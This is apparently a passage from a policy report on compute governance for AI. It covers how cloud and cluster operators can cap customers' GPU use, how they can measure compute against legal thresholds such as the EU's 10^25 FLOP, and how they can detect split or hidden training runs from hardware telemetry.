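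The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. By October 5 it had at least nine Democratic and two Republican cosponsors, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. If he has to reintroduce it, its chances in the House may improve, because Democrats will control the chamber and have elected him to their leadership. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that with a Republican in the White House, the scope and timing of any AI law remain uncertain.

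## Limiting how much compute a customer or job can use

A regulator may want to reduce a customer's computing power or limit the size of the models it trains, instead of ending all use of a model by withdrawing it. Operators already limit customers' use of chips, hours, watts or network connections, mainly so that one customer can't take GPUs that others need. None of these limits covers the total number of operations used for one model across jobs, accounts and months, although the best-known legal threshold for AI training is a number of operations.

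The table gives a real setting for each kind of limit, with example values.

| Limit | Setting | What it limits | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud quota | `GPU_FAMILY:NVIDIA_H100` | GPUs held at once, per project and region | New machines fail to start |
| AWS quota | "Running On-Demand P instances" | Virtual processors in use at once, per account and region | New machines fail to start |
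| Slurm, GPUs | `GrpTRES=gres/gpu=752` | GPUs an account uses at once | New jobs wait |
| Slurm, GPU time | `GrpTRESMins=gres/gpu=421000000` | GPU-minutes an account has used | Running jobs end and no new ones start |
| Kubernetes quota | `requests.nvidia.com/gpu: 4` | GPUs a team requests at once | Kubernetes refuses the request |
| Split GPU | `nvidia-smi -i 0 -mig 1` | Share of one GPU | Programs can't use the rest of the GPU |
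| Power cap | `nvidia-smi -pl 500` | Watts per GPU | The GPU slows down |
| Clock cap | `nvidia-smi -lgc 1500,1500` | Cycles per second | The GPU runs no faster |
| Network partition | InfiniBand partition key | Which servers can exchange data | The network drops the traffic |

All of these restrict the work itself once the operator has turned them on. Other tools only report usage, such as the alarm AWS customers can set to warn them when they approach a quota.

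### Cloud quotas

Google Cloud sets a quota for each GPU model in each region and another for all GPUs across all regions. It counts reserved GPUs as well as those in running machines, so a customer can use up its quota with idle GPUs. It also keeps separate quotas for standard rentals, long commitments and cheaper machines that it can take back, and it lists two kinds of H100 server separately. An operator with the same system might have to set six quotas to limit one customer's H100s in one region.

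AWS sets a quota on the number of virtual processors a customer can use in its P family of GPU servers. A request for a new server fails if it would take the customer over the quota, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*. In AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, the default quota is zero, so new customers can't start any of these servers until AWS raises it, according to that cloud's edition of *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*. The quota is only a rough limit on AI computing because it counts virtual processors regardless of the type of server.

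AWS automatically raises a customer's quotas as the customer uses more, and Google may do so too. A regulator that relies on a quota should therefore require the operator to freeze it.

### Limits in the scheduler

Slurm can limit both the number of GPUs an account uses at once and the total GPU-minutes it uses over time. Of today's controls, the GPU-minute limit most closely resembles a legal limit on training. When an account reaches the GPU-minute limit, Slurm ends the account's running jobs and starts no new ones. But SchedMD's *Resource Limits* describes several settings that can make this limit ineffective.

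Slurm doesn't enforce these limits by default. The operator has to turn enforcement on, and should then test it with a small account.

Slurm also discounts past use, because operators use the same records to share GPUs fairly. With a half-life of seven days, an hour of GPU time counts as half an hour a week later. If customer B ran all its 6,000 GPUs continuously, its recorded use would level off at about 1.5 million GPU-hours and never reach a cap of 7 million. Even a customer using all 20,000 GPUs at the reference site would stay below 5 million. The operator can prevent this by setting the NoDecay option for a class of jobs. It also has to check that Slurm isn't set to reset the total periodically.

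Operators can turn on a "safe" mode, in which Slurm starts a job only if the account has enough GPU-minutes left for the job to finish. This keeps customers from losing work halfway through. The drawback for a regulator is that Slurm won't end such a job for exceeding the limit, even if the operator lowers the limit after the job starts.

A customer may also be able to bypass a limit on one GPU model by requesting "a GPU" without naming the model, because Slurm may then assign the restricted model without applying the limit. SchedMD calls this a design limitation and suggests a short script that rejects requests that don't name a model. Every GPU at the reference site is an H100, so the operator can instead set a limit that covers all GPU types.

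Kubernetes can limit the number of GPUs requested in each namespace, a named section of the cluster that usually belongs to one team. It has no built-in quota for GPU-hours. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* documentation for version 1.35, a quota applies only in a namespace where an administrator has created one, so a customer who could create a new namespace could run jobs there without a quota.

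Lowering a quota in Kubernetes does not stop work that is already running, and neither does lowering a limit on the number of GPUs in Slurm. An operator ordered to halve B's use therefore has to cancel enough running jobs as well as lower the limit.

### Splitting GPUs

Operators can also give a customer part of a GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own memory and compute cores. NVIDIA's *Getting Started with MIG* lists the smallest instance on a 40-gigabyte A100 as having about 5 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, that instance could hold a model of at most 5 billion parameters, about 1% of the size of Llama 3 405B.

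MIG was meant for sharing GPUs among small jobs, but it also makes large training runs difficult. According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations*, MIG instances on different GPUs can't exchange data directly, and they don't support NCCL, the software library that most training programs use to combine results from many GPUs. So Customer C could run small models but would struggle to train a large one. Network cards can still read an instance's memory, so C might be able to write its own replacement for NCCL, though it would probably be slower.

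The split greatly harms legitimate users because it makes any model too big for one GPU impractical to run. On H100s and newer GPUs, the split also disappears when the server restarts or someone reloads the driver, so the operator needs software that restores it each time.

### Power and clock caps

A power cap slows a GPU by limiting how much power it can draw. On the DGX H100, the operator can set the cap from 200 to 700 watts per GPU, so even the lowest setting leaves the GPU running.

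Power caps are one of the few limits that work on bare metal. Customer A can change the cap on its own servers, but the operator can set another through the management controller. NVIDIA's *Managing Power Capping* explains that the GPU follows the lowest cap that applies to it. Enrico's *Cannot set GraceHopper PowerCap over 700W* describes a user who could not raise the cap on a 900-watt chip above 700 watts from the operating system until they also raised it in the controller.

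However, a large cut in power can cause a much smaller cut in computing speed. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) measured the speed of matrix arithmetic on H100s under different power caps. Raising the cap from 200 to 400 watts increased speed greatly, but each 100-watt step between 500 and 700 watts added only about 10%. If A's training responded similarly, a 500-watt cap would make a 24-day run about five days longer. This estimate is rough because the test used 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or shorter ones. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (2026) ran actual training jobs under caps of 200 to 700 watts, but on no more than 32 GPUs, a small fraction of what A uses.

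Power caps are even less suitable for limiting a chatbot. A GPU generating an answer spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so it may never draw enough power to reach the cap. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested a Blackwell GPU answering one request at a time. The GPU produced about 48 tokens (short pieces of text) per second under every cap tested from 400 to 600 watts, but only about a third as many at 300 watts. None of the caps tested would have let an operator slow this chatbot by 20%.

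A clock cap limits how many cycles a GPU's cores complete each second. It lowers power use even when the GPU is waiting for memory, but it may barely slow the work. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) found that a clock cap could save up to 32% of the energy used to generate text while reducing speed by less than 1%. The cap can therefore lower an operator's electricity bill, but it is little use as a restriction on text generation. Setting it also requires administrator rights, which A has on its own servers, and NVIDIA provides another command that removes it.

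### Network partitions

Network partitions limit the size of a job without reducing the number of GPUs a customer has. On InfiniBand, the operator gives each server one or more partition keys, and two servers can exchange data only if they share a key. The operator could divide A's 1,500 servers into 16 groups of at most 94. A could still use every GPU, but no single job could run across more than 752 of them on that network.

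The operator would also have to partition the Ethernet network, because otherwise A could connect the groups over slower links. Developers are getting better at training over such links, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distributed training among the main threats to regulation based on computing power. Partitions also don't stop A from training 16 separate models.

In a managed cluster, the operator can also limit the number of GPUs each Slurm job can use. B could get around this limit by starting eight jobs of 750 GPUs each that work on the same model, so the operator would also need partitions between the jobs.

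### From GPUs to operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't prohibit training above this threshold, but the number is useful for comparing different kinds of cap. A simple formula gives the compute used:

training compute = number of GPUs × peak speed × utilization × time in seconds

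Utilization is the share of the chip's peak speed that the training run achieves, assumed here to be 40%. An H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

Suppose C is a covered company under the US rule on remote access, and the operator keeps it just below the threshold of 12 million TPP by limiting it to 94 servers, or 752 GPUs. C could then compute at this rate:

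752 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 2.97 × 10^17 FLOP per second

At that rate, it would reach the EU threshold in about 390 days:

10^25 ÷ (2.97 × 10^17) ≈ 3.36 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 390 days

The limit on chip speed therefore delays a training run of this size but doesn't prevent it. Customer A, with 12,000 GPUs, would need only about 24 days.

To turn the threshold into a cap that an operator can meter, divide it by the number of operations that one GPU performs in an hour:

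10^25 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 7 million GPU-hours

In Slurm, this is the limit of 421 million GPU-minutes in the table above. That much compute would cost about $14 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A customer using more GPUs at once would reach the limit sooner.

| Customer | GPUs | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| C, limited to 94 servers | 752 | 390 |
| C | 2,000 | 146 |
| B | 6,000 | 49 |
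| A | 12,000 | 24 |
| Whole reference site | 20,000 | 15 |

The conversion depends on the assumed utilization, number format and GPU model. A customer that achieves 50% utilization would perform 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in 7 million GPU-hours. An H100's peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers, so a customer at 40% utilization would reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP. B200s are more than twice as fast as H100s, so the same number of GPU-hours would allow even more. A cap in GPU-hours therefore has to specify the GPU model.

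A cautious regulator could assume 60% utilization, which lowers the cap to about 4.7 million GPU-hours. But a customer whose software achieves only 30% would then have to stop at half the threshold. A chip that counted its own operations would avoid this problem, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such meters as still needing research and development.

### Whether to cap rate, total or cluster size

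The best cap depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* distinguishes between restrictions on training, inference and post-training, which is the further training developers give a model after its main training run. According to the paper, if a dangerous model already exists, limits on training matter less and the restrictions have to focus on the model's use.

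A cap on total GPU-hours works well for limiting training, because a customer can't get around it by training more slowly. But answering chatbot users' requests also consumes GPU-hours. A company running a chatbot on 12,000 GPUs would use up a cap of 7 million GPU-hours in 24 days without training anything, and its users would then lose the service. To avoid this, the regulator would have to apply the cap only to training, which requires a way to distinguish training from other work.

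A cap on rate limits how many GPUs a customer can use at once, and therefore how many copies of a model it can run. At one byte per parameter, C's 94 servers could run 94 copies of a model the size of Llama 3 405B. If that were too many, the operator could reduce the number of servers. A legitimate service under the cap would stay online, but it might be slow or turn users away at busy times. A company training a permitted model would finish later.

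Post-training is hard to limit with either cap. If it took 1% of the compute of a 10^25 FLOP training run, C could finish it on 752 GPUs in about four days.

A cap on cluster size does the least harm to most chatbots, because each copy of the model needs only one or a few servers. It does the most harm to companies that train large models for harmless purposes and to scientists who run simulations across thousands of GPUs. The regulator also has to choose the size carefully. A US executive order of October 2023, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, required cloud providers to report clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed with 16-bit numbers would take about 101,000 H100s, five times as many as the reference site has. At 40% utilization, a cluster at the threshold could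 perform 10^25 FLOP in less than three days.

A regulator could combine a cap on the number of GPUs with a cap on GPU-hours. For example, an operator could let any customer run jobs on up to 752 GPUs for any length of time, and count GPU-hours only for larger jobs. This would exempt most chatbots but still count large training runs. However, a customer could still reach 10^25 FLOP by running 752 GPUs for 13 months.

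Warnings can also reduce the harm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which operators track each customer's chip-hours, without looking at its code or data, and warn it at set fractions of a legal threshold. With warnings at 50% and 80% of 7 million GPU-hours, A would receive the first after about 12 days and the second a week later. It would then have a few days to show that it was running a chatbot or ask for permission to continue.

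Quotas already block some people who pose no plausible risk. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a post on a Google forum, a developer adapting a Korean text-to-speech model needed one small GPU for 50 to 100 hours a month. The developer's quota was zero, the website didn't allow a request for more, and Google's system automatically rejected a request made another way. A large customer can usually call a salesperson about this. A regulator that wants strict default quotas should also require a quick way for small users to get an increase.

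### How customers and staff get around limits

Administrators can raise most of these limits with a single command. In Slurm the change takes effect immediately. An administrator can also bypass the limit without changing it, by creating a class of jobs whose GPU time counts as zero. The Kubernetes documentation advises operators to restrict who can change or delete a quota. For a legal limit, the operator should also log every change and require a second person to approve it, because the staff who can raise the limit work for a company that earns more when customers use more compute.

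When each account has its own quota, a customer can easily get more compute by splitting work across accounts. Google Cloud says that use in one project doesn't reduce the quota available in another, so a customer with two projects and a quota of 752 H100s in each could use 1,504. With Slurm, the operator can place all of a customer's accounts under one parent account and limit their combined use. But these limits apply separately to each cluster, and no operator can limit what a customer rents from a competitor.

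A customer can also split its work over time. If a cap of 7 million GPU-hours resets on January 1, the customer could use all of it in December, save a checkpoint, and use another 7 million in January to continue training the same model. Training would then have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, although the customer stayed within the cap each year. Slurm would record only the account's GPU use, because it can't reliably detect that two jobs trained the same model. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the total compute used to train a model across all its checkpoints.

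On bare metal, A can remove scheduler quotas, clock caps and GPU splits. The operator can still impose a total cap by taking the servers back on a set date. A's 12,000 GPUs provide 288,000 GPU-hours a day, so the operator would have to reclaim them after 24 days to enforce a cap of 7 million GPU-hours. That total would include every hour A held the servers, even when the GPUs were idle or answering chatbot requests.

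## Measuring how much compute each customer has used

The number of hours a customer rents servers only roughly indicates whether it has reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An operator that has to report against this threshold must estimate how many operations each customer performed, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The operator can use rental records to calculate the most operations a customer could have performed, or GPU measurements to estimate how many it actually performed. The operator has rental records for every customer, while measurements give a better estimate but are mostly controlled by the customer on bare-metal servers.

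### The upper bound from rental records

The first method multiplies the number of GPUs by their peak speed and the time in seconds. This is the earlier formula for training compute without the utilization factor.

Customer A holds 12,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. With 16-bit numbers, its maximum is:

12,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 7,776,000 ≈ 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP

At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, A would perform about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

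The maximum is sometimes enough to show that a customer stayed below a regulatory threshold. The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A could not have reached that number in 90 days with 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers its maximum doubles to 1.8 × 10^26, so the operator would also need to know which number format A used. The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is harder to rule out, because A would stay below it only if its average utilization were under 11%.

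### How many H100s it takes to reach 10^26

Heim and colleagues use the same method to work out which customers could cross the US threshold. In a footnote, they estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. The H100's peak speed gives a lower number:

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.34 × 7,776,000) ≈ 38,000 GPUs

This assumes that the arithmetic is 16-bit and dense (it doesn't skip zeros), that every GPU works on the same run for all 90 days, and that the 34% already allows for interruptions. Under those assumptions, 60,000 H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. The footnote gives no peak speed, but its figure would be right for a chip with a peak of about 630 trillion operations per second, or for H100s at 22% utilization.

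The difference matters if a regulator uses the number to decide which customers to watch. A customer with 40,000 H100s could cross the threshold in 86 days, and a regulator that watched only customers with 60,000 or more would miss that customer.

### What "GPU utilization" measures

The second method measures the share of peak speed instead of assuming it is 40%. Most monitoring tools display a figure called "GPU utilization", which comes from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), a library that lets programs read a GPU's sensors through its driver. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of time during which at least one kernel, a program running on the GPU, was executing, so it does not measure the share of peak speed.

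An H100 has 132 groups of cores, but a kernel that kept only one of them busy would show 100% utilization. So would a kernel that spent most of its time waiting for data from memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) adds that the definition of utilization varies between manufacturers and chip generations, so two chips with the same reading may be doing very different amounts of work. If A's GPUs showed 95% and the operator took this as the share of peak speed, the operator would estimate 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than twice what A performed if its GPUs achieved 40% of peak speed.

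NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reads more detailed counters inside the chip. One measures how much of the time the groups of cores are active, but NVIDIA's *Profiling* warns that cores waiting for memory count as active too. Tensor activity is a better measure of compute. It is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are working. These cores multiply matrices and do nearly all the arithmetic in AI. A customer could keep the reading low by using the GPU's ordinary cores, but on an H100 those perform only a sixteenth as many operations per cycle as the tensor cores.

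At NVIDIA, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, combine tensor activity with clock speed:

share of peak speed = tensor activity × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

A GPU with 50% tensor activity at 80% of its maximum clock speed is therefore running at 40% of its peak. The clock speed needs to be averaged over many samples because it can change by hundreds of megahertz several times a second.

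In controlled tests on matrix multiplication, the estimate was within two percentage points of the true figure after correcting for the extra operations GPUs perform when they pad matrices with zeros to fill fixed-size blocks. Pedersen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between the estimate and the figures that training software reported for 608 real jobs. Some of the disagreement came from errors in the software. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54% of peak speed because it had miscounted the model's operations, while the counters showed 26%. A developer's declaration can therefore be wrong by a factor of two without any intent to deceive.

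The assumed 40% may also be too high. In a review of several large NVIDIA clusters, training averaged about 20% of peak speed over two weeks. At that rate, A would have performed 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

Tensor activity counters don't show the number format, so the operator can't tell whether to double the total for 8-bit numbers. The counters also include calculations that chips repeat during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP although its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A law with a compute threshold should specify whether repeated calculations count.

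### Who collects the data

The table lists the main data sources and how easily a customer could falsify each one. An operator that trains its own models could alter almost all of them.

| Source | Who collects it | How often | How hard it is for a customer to falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Operator, always | Per rental, in units from seconds to months | Very hard |
| Scheduler logs | Operator for customer B; customer A keeps its own | Per job, if the operator has turned on job accounting | Hard for B, but they miss programs started outside the scheduler |
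| NVML readings | Whoever controls the operating system | New values one to six times a second, if a program asks for them | Easy on bare metal |
| DCGM counters | Whoever has administrator rights on the server | Once a second by default, once collection is on | Easy on bare metal |
| Network traffic | Operator, for maintenance and sometimes billing | Varies | Possible to disguise, usually at a cost in speed |
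| Power draw | Operator, through management controllers or meters | Varies | Hard to fake the reading, easier to change how much power the work uses |

The operator may already be collecting the readings it needs for customer B. Many operators run DCGM Exporter, a program that passes DCGM's readings to a monitoring system. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* lists tensor activity, clock speed, power and energy among the readings the program collects by default. The program takes these readings every 30 seconds unless the operator changes the interval, according to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter*. The labels that connect each GPU to a Kubernetes job are off by default, so the operator has to turn them on.

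Defaults differ in other software. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* explains that an administrator must enable the detailed counters in Run:ai, NVIDIA's own scheduler. Google Cloud's monitoring agent takes readings once a minute, according to Google Cloud's *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)*.

A reading every minute is frequent enough for a run that lasts months, and collecting it need not disturb customers. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher et al., 2026) describes reading the detailed counters through NVML once a minute for four weeks on a system in normal use. It reports no observed interference with other measurement tools.

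Network records help divide A's total compute among workloads. If two groups of A's servers had no fast connection between them, they probably did not work on the same training run. Heavy traffic to another data center could mean that machines there took part in a run.

Power is the hardest measurement to convert into operations. It can disprove a claim that servers were idle, but it does not rise in proportion to the work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied an operator trying to hide work from an inspector with a trusted power meter. They found that on A100 GPUs the meter alone is a weak check, because in the worst case it could not rule out hidden work as large as everything the machine could have done in the declared number format. The inspector could set a much tighter limit on hidden work by also rerunning the declared work under known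 conditions. The chip's own counters would measure work more directly, but Kimpson and colleagues note that an inspector could trust them only with tamper-resistant ways of reading them, which do not yet exist.

### Servers the operator can't measure

The operator runs no software on A's bare-metal servers, so it depends on A for the counters. A could install the agent for Fleet Intelligence, a free NVIDIA service that collects GPU telemetry and is open to cloud customers as well as operators. But A would still administer the servers, so it could stop the agent or alter the data it reads.

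Gaps in the records can have legitimate causes. Some of NVIDIA's developer tools need the same counters as DCGM, so NVIDIA advises pausing DCGM's collection while they run, and DCGM returns blank values during the pause. If an operator counted the blanks as zero, customers would have an easy way to hide work. The operator could instead assume that the GPUs ran at peak speed during any gap. For A, a ten-day gap would add 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to reach the EU threshold, so A would have a strong reason to keep its records complete.

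Customer C poses a similar problem because monitoring software for rented virtual machines usually runs inside the machine, where C controls it. Google Cloud's agent, for example, reads from a copy of DCGM on the same machine.

Confidential computing can also hide the counters, because they reveal something about the work. The operator then has only the rental records and outside measurements such as power use. Heim and colleagues mention early research on letting customers use confidential computing to prove how much compute they used.

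### Several workloads under one total

Even an exact total does not show what the customer did with the compute. A could have used its 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP for one training run well above the EU threshold, for four runs just below it, or to run a chatbot all year. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its data center for inference and 20% for training, but is using all of it to train one model. If A did the same, it would declare 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training, a fifth of the true figure, and appear to be under the threshold.

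*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that an inspector estimate the total compute, check the workloads a developer declares, and compare their sum with the total. If the checked workloads account for nearly all of it, too little compute is left for a large secret training run. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would take up 27% of A's 3.7 × 10^25, so the inspector would have to account for more than 73% of the total to rule it out. An inspector who did not trust the utilization figure and started from the upper bound would have to account for more than 89%.

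In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of this kind of accounting as medium and put the development time at less than a year. One complication is that repeated calculations make the measured operations exceed the declared ones even when the developer is honest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests limiting how many operations the chips may perform for each operation the model strictly requires.

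The comparison is easier for B than for A. The operator can match the counters to B's jobs in the scheduler, so an inspector can check B's total job by job. To do the same for A, the operator would need A's own scheduler logs.

### Records that no longer exist

An investigation may begin months after a training run ends. Operators normally keep invoices for years for tax reasons, but may delete detailed measurements much sooner. Heim and colleagues found that operators set their own retention periods for different kinds of records. Prometheus, which many of them use to store GPU readings, keeps data for 15 days by default. If an investigator asked for A's readings the day after its 90-day run ended, a site with that setting would have only the last sixth of them.

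The readings take up too little space for storage costs to justify deleting them. One reading every 30 seconds from each of the 20,000 GPUs at the reference site makes about 58 million readings a day, which take up less than a gigabyte at 16 bytes each. The operator could also keep only a daily total for each GPU, which would reveal less about how customers work.

DCGM Exporter has optional counters that keep running totals of clock cycles and of cycles in which the GPU was multiplying matrices. The operator can subtract an earlier reading from a later one to find the use in between, so a few missing readings have little effect on the measured total.

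### Training split between operators

A developer can also divide a training run so that no operator sees all of it. Suppose it rents 12,000 H100s from each of three operators in turn, for 90 days each, and moves its checkpoint from one to the next. At 40% utilization, each operator would record 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, but the whole run would use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the 2023 US threshold. The developer could instead use all three sites at once and exchange updates between them.

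Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, name this practice after "structuring" in banking, where customers split a large transaction into small ones to avoid a report. They propose detecting it in two steps:

1. Each operator compares a workload's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers with set thresholds. It flags the workload as possible training if any of the three is too high. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging workloads from 10^24, so that the parts of a divided run still show up.
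2. A central body combines each customer's flagged workloads from all operators. It adds up those that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. It then inspects the customer if the combined total or the combined speed is too high.

The speed test is meant to catch developers who divide a run into many short parts, because each part still has to run fast if the developer wants to finish in a reasonable time. A developer could evade the test by staying below the speed limit, but Seferis and Fist would set that limit so low that the run would take at least three years, by which time competitors would have moved on.

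That limit is very low compared with today's clusters. Performing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second, which 1,070 H100s can reach at peak speed. Customers A, B and C all have more than that, so the central body would inspect all three even if they ran only chatbots. For the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, the limit would be 107 H100s, or 14 servers. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect fewer than ten operators, and few customers, to be able to train the most advanced models. This argument is reasonable at 10^26, but at 10^25 the body would have to inspect many ordinary companies.

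To combine the workloads, the central body would need these records from every operator:

- an identifier for each customer that is the same at all operators;
- when each large workload started and ended;
- the hardware it used, with estimates of its speed and total operations;
- the bandwidth between its servers;
- how much data it exchanged with other sites, and when.

Operators already collect most of this data. Seferis and Fist suggest using identifiers in place of company names to protect customers' privacy. But a developer with three shell companies would receive three identifiers unless the operators' ownership checks had linked the companies.

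Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political, because countries would have to agree on a common body and procedure. The think tank CNAS (2026) wrote in June that even within the United States, cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or share that information with the government. The November rule on remote access would not fill this gap, because its threshold is not based on the number of operations.

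Runs divided between sites that work at the same time are the hardest to detect. In ordinary training, the sites would exchange about as much data after every step as the whole model contains, which would be obvious. Researchers have reduced this traffic about 500-fold, but the experiments that Seferis and Fist cite involved only 32 GPUs and models of up to a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist argue that the traffic from training a leading model would stand out even if it were reduced a thousandfold, but admit that their method would fail if the parts of a run could train almost independently. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more pessimistic and finds that the technical conditions seem to favor evaders.

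Seferis and Fist support their method by reasoning through possible cases and have not tested it on real operators' records. The method also depends on each operator flagging the right workloads. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* warns that the method fails if customers can make training look like something else.

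## Telling AI training from other work without reading the code

To enforce a cap that applies only to training, an operator must be able to tell training from other work, such as running a chatbot. Seferis and Fist's method for finding training runs split between operators requires the same ability. Heim and colleagues call this workload classification, and it relies on outside signs such as power draw. Several research groups tested it on real GPUs in 2026, and their classifiers recognized ordinary training very reliably. But they tested at most eight GPUs at a time, and where hidden training is rare, even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

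### How training differs from inference

Training repeats a cycle of three phases. In the forward pass, the GPUs run a batch of data through the model and compare its predictions with the correct answers. In the backward pass, they calculate how to change each model parameter to reduce the error. In the optimizer update, they make those changes. Inference needs only the forward pass.

The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computing as processing the same text with a finished model. The operator can't identify training from this difference alone, because the operator can't see how much text a job processes. A GPU that draws a lot of power may be training on a small amount of text or running a finished model on a larger amount.

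The timing of the phases is more informative. A GPU's power draw dips briefly during the optimizer update because the GPU spends most of that time moving data in and out of memory. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that this update helps most in recognizing training. When many GPUs train one model, they also have to exchange results in every cycle, which lowers their power draw by roughly 30% during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes the resulting pattern as repeating about once a second.

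A chatbot's power draw is usually less regular than that of training, because requests arrive at random and vary in length. The GPU first processes the user's prompt, which takes intensive calculation much like a forward pass in training. It then generates the answer, and spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. Of these two steps, prompt processing is easier for a classifier to confuse with training.

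### How a classifier works

To build a classifier, researchers record GPUs doing known work, label the recordings and cut them into windows of a few seconds. For each window they calculate features, such as the average power, how much it varies and how regularly it repeats. The main 2026 studies use a random forest, which builds hundreds of decision trees from the labeled windows and classifies each new window by combining the trees' votes.

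A simple rule based on how many operations a program performs for each byte it moves from memory would not work as well. Rahman and Tajdari tested such a rule in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Of 286 ways of running work other than training on an H100, 101 fell within the range typical of training.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged classification likely feasible and cited a classifier that had reached 95% accuracy. That classifier, from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), had to identify which of 26 types of neural network each job was training. It didn't have to separate training from inference, because all 3,430 jobs in the data were AI training. The data came from *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) and were collected on NVIDIA's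 older V100 GPUs.

The 95% may also be too high. Some jobs used several GPUs, and Weiss and colleagues appear to have split the 19,481 GPU recordings, rather than the jobs, between the classifier's training and test data, so recordings of the same job could be in both.

Tang and colleagues had earlier reached 93% accuracy using one minute from the middle of each job. The same method reached only 82% with the first minute, perhaps because many jobs begin by loading data similarly. An operator should therefore not classify a job by its first minute.

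### Readings from the GPU's own sensors

Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings a second through NVML, the library that reads a GPU's sensors: how busy the GPU and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the rest of the server. None of these reveals the customer's code or data.

The study included 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The results below are for 30-second windows.

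| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | Share of all windows that got the right label |
| Recall | 98.9% | Share of training windows that the classifier flagged |
| False-positive rate | 3.06% | Share of other windows that it flagged by mistake |
| Precision | 97.4% | Share of flagged windows that really were training |

Accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows. The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari built it from recordings of eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, it was more than 99% accurate whichever model was left out. A classifier built from a single consumer GPU did much worse, often getting fewer than half the windows right on data center GPUs. An operator therefore needs examples from a range of hardware before relying on the labels.

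It would also need to take readings more often than every 30 seconds, DCGM Exporter's default, which gives only one reading per window. Nine readings a second from each of the reference site's 20,000 GPUs would produce about 250 gigabytes a day at 16 bytes per reading. The operator could avoid storing all this by running the classifier on each server and keeping only the labels.

At the reference site, this method suits customer B best, because A and C usually control the readings from their own GPUs.

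### Sensors outside the GPU

An inspector who doesn't trust software readings can measure the electric current a GPU draws. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and took about 10 million samples a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data.

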